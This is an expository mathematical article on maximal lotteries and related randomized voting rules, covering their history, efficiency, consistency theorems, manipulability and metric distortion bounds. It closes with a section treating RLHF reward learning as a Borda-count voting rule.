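Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, in a version that counts every majority victory as 1 and every defeat as −1, whatever the margin. Peter Fishburn studied them in depth in 1984 and allowed any payoff that depends on the margin and changes sign when the margin does. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, several later authors rediscovered the idea: the political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover in 1992, Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in 1993, the mathematicians David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan in 1995, and the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen in 2010.

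The variants agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner but can differ in a cycle. Kreweras's version gives each alternative in the cycle above probability 1/3, because it ignores that b beats c by a larger margin than in the other two comparisons. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker compared the variants in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Among those whose result stays the same when every voter is duplicated, only the version based on the margins is SD-efficient and ensures that no voter can get a dominating lottery by abstaining. It is also among the easiest to manipulate.

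*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes more recent work that uses maximal lotteries in rules with low distortion, a worst-case measure of lost welfare. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proposed using maximal lotteries to train language models.

### Efficiency and the incentive to vote

The expected majority margin is also a sum over voters:

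M(p, q) = Σ [chance that voter i prefers the draw from p − chance that she prefers the draw from q].

Each bracket is the draw-by-draw comparison from the section on weaker definitions. It agrees with stochastic dominance whenever one lottery dominates the other. If q dominated p for every voter, and strictly for at least one, then no bracket would be positive and at least one would be negative. M(p, q) would then be negative, so p would not be maximal. Every maximal lottery is therefore SD-efficient.

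The argument also covers ballots with ties. In the earlier profile with four voters, everyone preferred an even draw between a and b to random serial dictatorship. That draw is maximal, with an expected margin of 1/4 over the lottery that random serial dictatorship produces. In the example with four people and four rooms, the coin toss within each pair is also maximal. Researchers who study assignment problems call maximal lotteries popular random assignments.

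A similar calculation applies to abstention. Let p be maximal when a certain voter takes part and q when she abstains. The expected margin of p over q is at least zero with her ballot, because p is then maximal, and at most zero without it, because q is then maximal. Her ballot's contribution is the difference between these two margins, so it can't be negative. This means that she is at least as likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q as the reverse. Abstaining can therefore never give her a lottery that strictly dominates the one she gets by voting.

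This guarantee doesn't extend to expected utility. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. Every margin in the cycle is 2, so each alternative has probability 1/3. If a seventh voter joins with the ranking a, c, b, the margin of a over b rises to 3 and the other two fall to 1. The lottery then gives a and b probability 1/5 each and c probability 3/5, so her vote makes a, her favourite, less likely to win. If her utilities for a, c and b are 1, t and 0, her expected utility is 1/5 + 3t/5 if she votes and (1 + t)/3 if she abstains. Abstaining is better for her if t < 1/2. The two lotteries tie in the draw-by-draw comparison, since each gives her the better outcome with probability 1/3.

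In the talk *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, Brandt tabulated 11 voting paradoxes from a 2018 book by Felsenthal. Instant-runoff voting is subject to seven, including the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. Plurality is subject to five and Borda to three. The column for maximal lotteries has only one mark, in brackets, for the paradox in which additional support hurts an alternative.

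### Merging electorates

If two districts vote separately and the same lottery is maximal in both, it is also maximal for the combined electorate, because the combined margins are the sums of the districts' margins. Brandl and colleagues call this property population-consistency and suggest that it guards against a planner who divides the electorate strategically.

H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can satisfy this condition and always elect the Condorcet winner, even if it may declare ties. Nine voters are enough to show the conflict for a rule that treats voters and alternatives alike:

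- District 1 has the six voters of the equal cycle, so the rule must declare a tie between a, b and c.
- District 2 has two voters who rank b, a, c and one who ranks a, b, c, so b is the Condorcet winner.

Both districts accept b as a winner, so the combined electorate should accept it too. But in the combined electorate a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, so a is the Condorcet winner and b should lose.

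Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because the only maximal lottery in District 1 is the uniform one, not b for certain. The two districts therefore have no maximal lottery in common, so the condition doesn't restrict the outcome when they merge.

### Clones and new alternatives

Alternatives are clones if they are next to each other on every ballot, like two slightly different versions of the same proposal. Many rules let a party change the result by nominating clones. In the cycle where two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b, the Borda count elects b with 6 points to a's 5. If a's supporters nominate an inferior copy of a, which every voter ranks directly below a, then a gains a point on all five ballots and b on only two, so a wins by 10 to 8. The maximal lottery still assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c, and it assigns 0 to the copy.

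Maximal lotteries also meet a stricter condition, composition-consistency, which requires that clones together get the probability a single alternative would get in their place and share it as they would if they were the only alternatives. The random ballot meets only the first part. Suppose a is replaced by two clones, a₁ and a₂, and the two voters who rank a first prefer a₂ while the other three prefer a₁. The random ballot gives a₂ probability 2/5 and a₁ zero, although a₁ would get 3/5 in an election between the two.

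Adding an alternative that isn't a clone can help one that was losing. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer one alternative to another, so the first wins for certain. Adding a third alternative creates a cycle, which raises the loser's probability from 0 to 1/3. This can't happen with the random ballot, because a new alternative never increases the number of voters who rank an existing one first.

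### Two characterizations

Brandl and colleagues proved that these consistency conditions single out maximal lotteries:

*A probabilistic rule satisfies population-consistency and composition-consistency if and only if it returns all maximal lotteries at every profile.*

The rules considered here can return several lotteries at a profile, but only in exceptional cases. If a rule returns two lotteries, it must also return every mixture of them. A rule must respond continuously to changes in the electorate, and when there is one voter and two alternatives, it must elect the voter's favourite.

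Both consistency conditions are necessary. The random ballot satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. With at least four alternatives, the variant of maximal lotteries that cubes each margin satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. No deterministic rule of this kind satisfies both conditions. A weaker condition, that clones don't affect the chances of other alternatives, also suffices if the rule must elect Condorcet winners.

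The proof first shows that the two conditions imply majority rule when there are only two alternatives. For more alternatives, suppose a rule returned a lottery that isn't maximal. By renaming and cloning alternatives and merging electorates, one can then find a region of profiles, around the one where all rankings are equally common, in which the rule returns an even draw among the same two or more alternatives. But near that central profile, the rule must also elect any Condorcet winner. It would therefore return at least two lotteries throughout a small region, although it may do so only in exceptional cases.

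In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the theorem from fractions of voters to finite electorates. This version requires infinitely many possible alternatives. If the number of possible alternatives is finite but at least five, they can construct a rule that satisfies both conditions but sometimes returns additional lotteries.

The other characterization starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. It shows that only a dictatorship can combine voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and comparing any two alternatives solely by how voters compare those two. Brandl and Brandt, in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2020), considered lotteries instead of alternatives. If every voter compares lotteries draw by draw, the expected majority margin gives a collective comparison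 that meets both of Arrow's conditions. This comparison can be cyclic, but there is always a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats. Within a broad class of preferences over lotteries, only the draw-by-draw comparison makes the two conditions compatible.

This result offers less support for the rule when voters maximize expected utility, because they may all prefer a different lottery to the one the rule returns. If we remove the c-supporter from the five-voter example, a, b and c all tie with one another, so every lottery is maximal. The rule then treats an even draw between a and b as no worse than c for certain, even if all four voters value c at 0.9.

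### A lie that always pays

Maximal lotteries are ex post efficient and aren't random dictatorships, so by Gibbard's theorem they can't be strategyproof. They also fail the weak definition.

In the earlier cycle with margins of 1, 3 and 1, the lottery selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The probability of a is proportional to b's margin over c, so a voter who ranks b, c, a helps her last choice by ranking b above c. If one of the two voters with this ranking reports c, b, a instead, b's margin over c falls from 3 to 1, and each alternative wins with probability 1/3.

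| Her chance of | b | b or c |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking b, c, a | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Reporting c, b, a | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The new lottery strictly dominates the honest one. If her utilities are 1 for b, t for c and 0 for a, her expected utility rises from (1 + t)/5 to (1 + t)/3, a relative gain of two-thirds for any t. The rule is also perverse in Gibbard's sense, since moving b down on her ballot raises b's probability.

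Kreweras's version is immune to this lie because it returns the uniform lottery in both cases. A fourth alternative makes it manipulable too, even with only three voters:

- voter 1 ranks a, b, d, c
- voter 2 ranks b, c, d, a
- voter 3 ranks d, c, a, b

Every majority is 2 to 1, so the two versions coincide. The maximal lottery picks a, b and d with probability 1/3 each. If voter 2 swaps d and a in her reported ranking, the lottery instead picks a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. She prefers the new lottery because she prefers c to d.

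Brandt and Lederer use these two profiles, with a fifth alternative at the bottom of every ballot, to prove that ex post efficiency and weak strategyproofness conflict for neutral pairwise schemes. The result covers every variant of maximal lotteries, so changing the payoffs in the game, as Fishburn allowed, can't avoid the conflict.

### Lying when there is a Condorcet winner

If a profile has a Condorcet winner x, no single voter's lie can produce a lottery that dominates x for certain. Such a lottery could contain only x and alternatives that the voter already ranks above x, so her lie can't reduce x's margin over any of them. After her lie, x would still beat every other alternative in the lottery, so the lottery wouldn't be maximal.

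Brandl and colleagues, citing a 2013 work by Peyre, write that maximal lotteries can't be manipulated at such profiles. This is true under the weak definition but not under Gibbard's. The lie that creates a cycle in the five-voter example works here just as it does under the Condorcet rule. If both a-supporters move c to the bottom, the lottery becomes 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, and each of them gains if c is worth less than 3/4 to her.

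A lie can help in these cases only because it removes the Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the lie, the voter cannot gain by lying, whatever their utilities, because maximal lotteries then coincide with the Condorcet rule. Brandt and colleagues proved that, for an odd number of voters, mixtures of this rule and dictatorships are the only strategyproof and non-imposing schemes on profiles with a Condorcet winner. A scheme is non-imposing if each alternative wins for certain at some profile. The Condorcet rule also protects against lies by groups, as long as a Condorcet winner remains.

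This result can fail when cycles are allowed. Brandt and colleagues prove that on any larger set of profiles that is suitably connected by swaps of neighbouring alternatives, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and non-imposing. With three voters, adding the single profile with ballots abc, bca and cab is enough.

To see why, suppose that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, a scheme elects it with probability γ and uses a random dictatorship the rest of the time. In an added profile without a Condorcet winner, every alternative x is beaten by some alternative y. If the voters who prefer y to x move y to the top of their ballots, y becomes the Condorcet winner. Each ballot still has the same alternatives above x, so a strategyproof scheme must leave x's probability unchanged. In the new profile x isn't the Condorcet winner, so its probability comes only from the dictatorships. This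 is true of every alternative, and the dictatorships contribute only 1 − γ in total. The probabilities must sum to one, so γ is zero.

With an even number of voters, a single ballot can't change one Condorcet winner directly into another, because every winning margin is at least 2. This allows schemes that penalize the Condorcet winner. With four voters and three alternatives, for example, a scheme could give each alternative 1/3 for every first-choice vote and then take 1/3 away from the Condorcet winner. This scheme is strategyproof if only profiles with a Condorcet winner can occur, because a voter can't influence which alternative loses the 1/3. To rule out such schemes, Brandt and colleagues add a fixed ranking that breaks majority ties. The only strategyproof and non-imposing schemes are then the mixtures of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule with this tie-break.

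### How often the rule uses chance

Ties aside, maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. With five voters and three alternatives, 7,236 of the 7,776 possible profiles (93%) have a Condorcet winner. The other 540 are majority cycles, of which 360 have equal margins and give the uniform lottery, while 180 give probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Counting profiles in this way assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is unrealistic. Under this assumption, Fishburn calculated that a Condorcet winner exists with probability at least 63% for seven alternatives. Political scientists have argued that the assumption makes cycles look much more common than they are. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread.

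Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, used computer simulations to study how many alternatives such rules leave in contention. One set of simulations drew the preferences of 15 voters from a spatial model, in which voters prefer alternatives closer to their own position. Brandl and colleagues report that a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of the elections with three alternatives but only 59% of those with 50. Under various models with up to 30 alternatives, an average of fewer than four had any chance of winning under a maximal lottery. The random ballot, by comparison, gives some chance to every alternative that anyone ranks first.

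These results depend on voters' preferences having some structure. Fisher and Ryan showed that if a coin toss decided each majority contest, Kreweras's version would give a positive probability to half of the alternatives on average. A group choosing among many unrelated options could therefore face more randomness than the election studies suggest.

In a close cycle, a few votes can change the lottery considerably. Suppose that, among 1,001 voters, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a single vote. If one voter who ranks c directly above b swaps them, a's probability rises from 1/3 to 3/5. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons of AI models, where a small shift in the mix of evaluators can change the lottery even if no majority preference reverses. When the margins are hundreds of votes, a single ballot has little effect.

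Rivest and Shen recommended maximal lotteries for practical use and thought them probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting. Felsenthal and Machover considered the lottery fair but doubted that the public would accept so much reliance on chance. They wanted to consult public opinion first. Brandl and colleagues expect the rule to be more acceptable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Voters can leave their rankings on file, and good and bad luck tend to even out over many draws.

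## The welfare cost of strategyproofness

The random ballot gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but it can pass over a compromise that everyone likes. To measure this loss, researchers compare the welfare of the best alternative with the rule's expected welfare, in the worst case over all voter utilities consistent with the rankings. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced this ratio in 2006 and called it distortion.

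### Voters and alternatives as points

In the metric version, every voter and every alternative is a point, and a voter's cost is her distance from the winner. The points could be homes and possible sites for a library, or positions on a political spectrum. The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The social cost of an alternative x is the sum of its distances to all voters:

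SC(x) = Σ d(i, x), summed over all voters i.

Each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest, in either order if two are equally far away. The rule uses only these rankings. Its distortion is the largest possible value of

(expected social cost of the rule's lottery) / (lowest social cost of any alternative),

over all profiles and all distances that fit them.

Suppose voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b, and a and b are 2 apart. Two sets of positions fit these rankings:

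| Positions | Cost of a | Cost of b |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 at a, voter 2 halfway between a and b | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 1 halfway between a and b, voter 2 at b | 3 | 1 |

A deterministic rule must pick the same winner in both cases, so in one of them its winner has three times the lowest cost. A lottery that picks candidate a with probability p has an expected cost of 3 − 2p in the first case and 1 + 2p in the second. These add up to 4, so the larger is at least 2, and p = 1/2 makes both exactly 2. So no deterministic rule has distortion below 3, and no randomized rule has distortion below 2.

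The same reasoning limits the damage from any pairwise majority. Let o be the best alternative, let a share s of the n voters prefer o to x, and let D be the distance between o and x. A voter who prefers o is at most D farther from x than from o. A voter who prefers x is no farther from x than from o, so she is at least D/2 from o. Therefore SC(x) ≤ SC(o) + snD and SC(o) ≥ (1 − s)nD/2, which gives

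SC(x) / SC(o) ≤ (1 + s) / (1 − s).

A Condorcet winner has s below 1/2 against every rival, so its social cost is at most three times the minimum. A deterministic rule that guarantees distortion 3 even without a Condorcet winner was hard to find. The Copeland rule has distortion 5, and *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) reduced the bound to 4.236. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule with distortion 3.

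### Random dictatorship has distortion below 3

The random ballot is a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) and *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) both prove the bound of 3.

Suppose the rule draws voter i, whose favourite is f. For any other voter j, the triangle inequality gives

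d(j, f) ≤ d(j, o) + d(o, i) + d(i, f) ≤ d(j, o) + 2d(i, o),

because i is at least as close to f as to o. Voter i's own cost is at most d(i, o). Adding up the costs of all n voters gives at most SC(o) + 2(n − 1)d(i, o). On average over the draw, d(i, o) is SC(o)/n, so the expected social cost is at most

(3 − 2/n) · SC(o).

The bound is exact. Suppose x and y are 2 apart, n − 1 voters are at x, and the last voter is halfway between x and y but ranks y first. The voters' total distance is 1 to x and 2n − 1 to y. The random ballot elects y with probability 1/n, so the expected total distance to the winner is 3 − 2/n.

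The worst case requires a voter who is nearly indifferent between her favourite and another alternative, and the bound improves if voters have clear favourites. Anshelevich and Postl show that the distortion is below 2 + α if every voter's distance to her favourite is at most a fraction α of her distance to her second choice. It is therefore below 2 if every voter's favourite matches her position exactly.

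In the five-voter example, suppose a and b are 4 apart, with c midway between them. The two a-supporters are halfway between a and c, the two b-supporters are halfway between b and c, and the c-supporter is at c. The total distance from the voters is 4 for c and 10 for each of a and b. Random ballot chooses a, b and c with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so its expected total distance is 8.8, or 2.2 times the minimum.

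### Better rules for honest voters

If voters report their rankings honestly, randomized rules can achieve distortion below 3. Maximal lotteries have distortion exactly 3. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), reached 2.753 by mixing them with a second rule. The combined rule uses a maximal lottery with probability about 55%. Otherwise it removes alternatives that others clearly outperform and elects a random voter's favourite among the rest. The mixture works because each part does well on the distances where the other does badly.

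In 2026, Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*) and Ye (*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*) independently found a simpler mixture with distortion 5/2. It uses a maximal lottery half the time and a rule that Frank calls Integrated Veto the other half. Under Integrated Veto, each alternative starts with a score equal to its share of the first-choice votes. All voters then reduce scores at the same steady rate, each lowering the score of her least favourite alternative that still has a positive score, until every score is zero. An alternative's probability is proportional to its average score during this process. Ye also showed that changing the weights of the two rules can't lower the distortion, because at some profiles one set of distances brings the maximal lottery's distortion close to 3 and the veto rule's close to 2, and another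 set does the reverse.

The best current bound comes from stable lotteries, which Yu Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2020 for choosing committees. Suppose a random voter compares one alternative with k independent draws from a lottery and picks her favourite. The lottery is a stable k-lottery if no alternative beats the draws with probability above 1/(k + 1).

Such a lottery always exists. If the first player knew the opponent's lottery, she could copy it. All k + 1 alternatives would then come from the same lottery, so the opponent's alternative would be the voter's favourite among them with probability 1/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, the first player can do equally well without knowing the opponent's lottery.

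With k = 1, the rule is a maximal lottery. As k grows, a random voter is increasingly likely to find her favourite among the draws, and the rule approaches the random ballot. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* gives the exact distortion for every k. It is 3 at k = 1, falls to 7/3 at k = 2 and k = 3, and then rises back towards 3.

A stable k-lottery also equals the distribution of a random voter's favourite among k + 1 independent draws from it. In the five-voter example, the stable 2-lottery is 28% a, 20% b and 52% c. A b-supporter picks b if at least one of the three draws is b, which has probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The other voters pick b only if all three draws are b, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The average over the five voters is 0.4 × 0.488 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.2, which matches b's probability in the lottery.

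Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021), in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice*, identified a simple class of distances that always includes the worst case. Once we know how far each alternative is from the best one, the worst positions for the voters follow. In the five-voter example this leaves only two distances to vary for each possible best alternative, so the worst ratio is easy to calculate:

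| Lottery | a | b | c | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.33 |
| Half maximal lottery, half Integrated Veto | 19% | 13% | 67% | 2.17 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 28% | 20% | 52% | 2.09 |

Electing the Condorcet winner for certain gives the highest worst-case ratio here. If b and c are at the same point, the a-supporters are at a, and the other three voters are halfway between a and c, then the voters' total distance to c is 7/3 times their total distance to a. A lottery that gives a some chance lowers this ratio, but no lottery can bring the worst-case ratio at this profile below about 1.98.

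Two papers from 2026 refined the game further. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) chooses the number of draws at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10. If a voter prefers an alternative to one draw with probability r, they prefer it to all k draws with probability rᵏ. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* replaces rᵏ with a carefully chosen increasing function of r, which gives a distortion of at most 2.1248. Language models supplied the main ideas of both proofs, and both bounds rely on computer verification.

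There is little room for improvement. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that no rule can guarantee a metric distortion below 2.0261 with three alternatives, and that this limit rises to 2.11264 as the number of alternatives grows.

### No strategyproof rule beats the random ballot

Munagala and Wang write that no truthful randomized rule can have distortion below 3, and cite Feldman and colleagues. The proof by Feldman and colleagues covers rules under which each voter names a single alternative. For rules that use full rankings, the limit follows from Gibbard's theorem:

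*With n voters and at least three alternatives, every strategyproof scheme has metric distortion at least 3 − 2/n, and only the random ballot attains this bound.*

If all voters rank x first, they could all be located exactly at x, giving x a social cost of zero. A scheme that gives any other alternative a positive probability then has infinite distortion. A scheme with finite distortion must therefore elect a unanimous favourite with certainty, and the only strategyproof schemes that do so are random dictatorships. If the voters' weights are unequal, some voter has a weight above 1/n. Making her the lone supporter of y in the earlier example raises the ratio above 3 − 2/n.

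Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters can have any utilities. The triangle inequality doesn't exclude any of them, because adding the same large constant to every distance between a voter and an alternative makes the inequality hold without changing anyone's preferences among lotteries.

The randomized Copeland and randomized Borda rules therefore have infinite metric distortion with three or more alternatives, although both are strategyproof. Every rule with distortion below 3 in large electorates is manipulable, including the stable lotteries that improve on the random ballot.

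Requiring strategyproofness does not weaken the guarantee for a group that would otherwise use the best deterministic rule, since that rule's guarantee is also 3. Compared with the best randomized rule, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of about 1.41 to 1.42 (between 3/2.1248 and 3/2.11264).

The price disappears with two alternatives. Squared plurality is then strategyproof, because an extra vote for an alternative can only raise its probability. If a has a share s of the votes, the pairwise bound gives a distortion of at most

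1 + 2s(1 − s) / (s² + (1 − s)²),

which is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals 2.

Strategyproof rules can also do better if the alternatives' positions are public and not every ranking can occur. Feldman and colleagues designed the Spike rule for voters and alternatives on a line. It arranges the votes from left to right and draws one, with fixed probabilities that favour the middle. A voter can't gain by lying, because a lie can only move the drawn vote away from her favourite. With five voters, the probabilities are 3/24, 5/24, 8/24, 5/24 and 3/24, so in the five-voter example, with c between a and b, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. At the positions that gave the random ballot a ratio of 2.2, the Spike rule has a ratio of exactly 2.

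Its distortion on a line is 2, and no strategyproof rule can do better there, even if voters report their exact positions. The best deterministic strategyproof rule elects the candidate who receives the median vote and has distortion 3. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) shows that randomization helps more when two facilities are placed on a line. The best ratio is 7 for deterministic strategyproof rules and between 5/2 and 3 for mixtures of them.

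For known positions in the plane, Feldman and colleagues proved that any strategyproof rule using rankings has distortion at least 7/3, while the random ballot guarantees at most 3. Their results leave open where in this range the best rule lies.

### Utilities without a metric

Distances put all voters' costs on a common scale. Without distances, we can't tell from rankings how much one voter cares compared with another, so utilities must be normalized. The usual normalization requires each voter's utilities to be nonnegative and sum to one. Distortion is then the highest total utility of any alternative divided by the expected total utility of the alternative the rule selects.

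These ratios grow with the number of alternatives m. Shah reports that distortion is proportional to m² for the best deterministic rule and to √m for the best randomized rule, which is built on stable lotteries.

The harmonic rule comes close to √m. It is strategyproof because it is one of Barberà's point-voting schemes. Half the time, it picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, each voter's k-th choice gets 1/k points, and the rule picks an alternative with probability proportional to its total points. In the five-voter example, alternative a wins about 34% of the time, and b and c about 33% each.

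Its guarantee has a short proof. Let W be the best alternative's total utility and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

- A voter's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k to her, since she values k alternatives at least that highly. The best alternative therefore has at least W points out of a total of nH. The half of the rule that uses points contributes at least W²/(2nH) to expected utility.
- All alternatives together have a total utility of n, so the uniform half contributes n/(2m).

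The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so expected utility is at least W/√(mH). The distortion is therefore at most √(mH), which is about 23 with 100 alternatives, while a uniform draw alone can have a distortion of 100.

No strategyproof rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. By Barberà's formulas, an anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule gives each place on a ballot a fixed share of probability, and pairwise votes add at most 2/m for any alternative. If the k-th place gets much less than 1/k, the rule can give too little probability to an alternative that many voters rank k-th and value at 1/k. Shares of 1/k would prevent this for every place, but the total can't exceed one, so the rule must divide them by H. Averaging over all renamings extends the result to rules that favour some voters or alternatives. Strategyproofness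 therefore worsens the welfare guarantee by a factor of order √H, which is only 2.3 with 100 alternatives and 2.7 with 1,000.

The two measures favour different strategyproof rules. The random ballot does badly when each voter's utilities sum to one. Suppose every voter ranks x second, first choices are evenly spread over the other m − 1 alternatives, and each voter values her top two at 1/2 each. Then the total utility of x is m − 1 times that of any alternative that can win. The harmonic rule has infinite metric distortion because it can elect an alternative that everyone ranks last.

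In *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah designed a truncated harmonic rule that does well on both measures. Its metric distortion is 3 + ε, and its distortion for normalized utilities is at most proportional to √m · H/ε. With many alternatives, no strategyproof rule can match this combination, because finite metric distortion already requires a random dictatorship.

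In 2014, Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Peter Bro Miltersen studied a setting in which each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1 and ballots may contain scores. If everyone is honest, adding up the scores finds the best alternative, so the ratio is 1. They proved that in large electorates, every strategyproof rule's ratio grows at least as fast as m^(2/3). They also gave a strategyproof rule that uses only rankings and has a ratio that grows no faster than m^(3/4). Strategyproofness reduces welfare much more in this comparison because the manipulable rule can use the scores.

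### How much randomness is needed

Low distortion may require complicated probabilities over many alternatives, which voters may find hard to accept. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, studied rules that instead publish a short list of alternatives, possibly with repeats, and draw one entry uniformly at random. They proved that a list of some fixed length is enough for a distortion below 3, however many voters and alternatives there are.

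Their proof draws a list of independent samples from a maximal lottery. If the list is long enough, it has a positive chance of guaranteeing a distortion of at most 3 + ε, and the length needed depends only on ε. Combining such a list with one from a stable lottery, which does well where maximal lotteries do badly, brings the distortion below 3. Since a suitable list exists, the rule can find one by checking all short lists in order. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026) applies bounded randomness to the newer combination of maximal lotteries and Integrated Veto.

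Strategyproof rules can't achieve this in large groups. If a random dictatorship among n voters always uses a list of at most k entries, at most k voters have nonzero weight, so one of them has a weight of at least 1/k. Her vote alone can raise the ratio to 1 + 2(n − 1)/k. With 100 voters and ten entries, the ratio can reach 20.8.

### Typical elections, unlucky draws and dishonest votes

Worst-case ratios exaggerate the differences between rules in ordinary elections. Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, simulated five rules, including the random ballot, maximal lotteries and the 2.753 rule, on random profiles and real election data. The rules had similar average distortions, well below their guarantees. On many profiles with realistic structure, maximal lotteries were only slightly worse than the 2.753 rule. If all rankings are equally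 likely, the expected distortion of every reasonable rule approaches a value between 2 and 2 + 1/(m − 1) as the electorate grows. These averages still assume the worst distances for each profile, so the loss with typical distances could be even smaller.

Distortion also averages over the random draw, so a rule with low distortion can still elect a very bad alternative. If 99 voters are at x and one is halfway to y, the random ballot has an expected ratio of 2.98, but with probability 1% it elects an alternative whose total distance to the voters is 199 times the minimum. Maximal lotteries limit this risk. Cai and colleagues proved that the total distance for any alternative a maximal lottery can elect is at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12, times the minimum.

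The random ballot's guarantee also holds for strategic voters. The guarantees of 2.5 and 2.1248 apply only to honest rankings, so they don't limit the loss if voters lie. In the five-voter example, suppose again that a and b are 4 apart with c midway, but the a-supporters are now at a. The b-supporters are still halfway between b and c, and the c-supporter is at c. The social costs of a, b and c are 8, 12 and 6, so c is the best alternative, and a maximal lottery elects it if everyone is honest.

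If both a-supporters move c to the bottom, the lottery puts 3/5 on a and 1/5 each on b and c. This lowers each a-supporter's expected cost from 2 to 1.2 but raises the expected social cost from 6 to 8.4, or 1.4 times the minimum. The manipulated maximal lottery is still better than the random ballot, whose ratio at these positions is 1.53. If the b-supporters respond by ranking c first, c becomes the Condorcet winner again and the loss disappears.

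## Lotteries and honest feedback in AI training

Developers use human judgements to decide which answers a language model should give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, which scores responses to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators disagree, the scores determine which responses the model learns to give, so the training procedure acts as a voting rule.

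### Reward learning as a Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(y) is the score of y. Equal scores give each response an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in an idealized case these scores rank the responses by Borda count. The case assumes unlimited comparisons for a single prompt and lets each response have any score. The best fit then satisfies, for every response y,

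average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of annotators who prefer y to z,

where both averages run over the responses z that y could be compared with. If all comparisons are equally likely, the right-hand side is proportional to y's Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

Suppose the five voters in the running example are annotators and a, b and c are responses. Their Borda scores are 5, 4 and 6, and the fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and 0.54. (Only the differences matter.)

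Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving too far from the base model, its version before this training. With ideal training, the probability of y is proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(βr(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the base model produces all three responses equally often, the results are:

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
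| 1 | 32.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.4% | 93.4% |

A language model that samples its answers is already a lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe it as a rule that turns annotators' preferences into a probability for every possible response.

This rule is manipulable. If one of the a-supporters ranks c last, as in the earlier Borda example, all three rewards become equal and each response has probability 1/3. With β = 10, this raises the probability of a from 6.2% to 33.3%. If she values a at 1 and b at 0, she gains when she values c below about 0.45. A stronger penalty reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, since with β = 1 she still gains when she values c below about 0.09.

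Developers often replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that the rewards then rank responses by their Copeland scores. In the example, c still comes first, and the same lie creates a three-way tie.

The incentive to lie comes from the way developers use the rewards. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers questions with two options by choosing at random with the fitted probabilities. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and the model faces the same mix of questions as in training, it has the same average effect on each person's welfare as drawing a random annotator for each question and following her choice. This procedure is strategyproof if annotators answer without random error.

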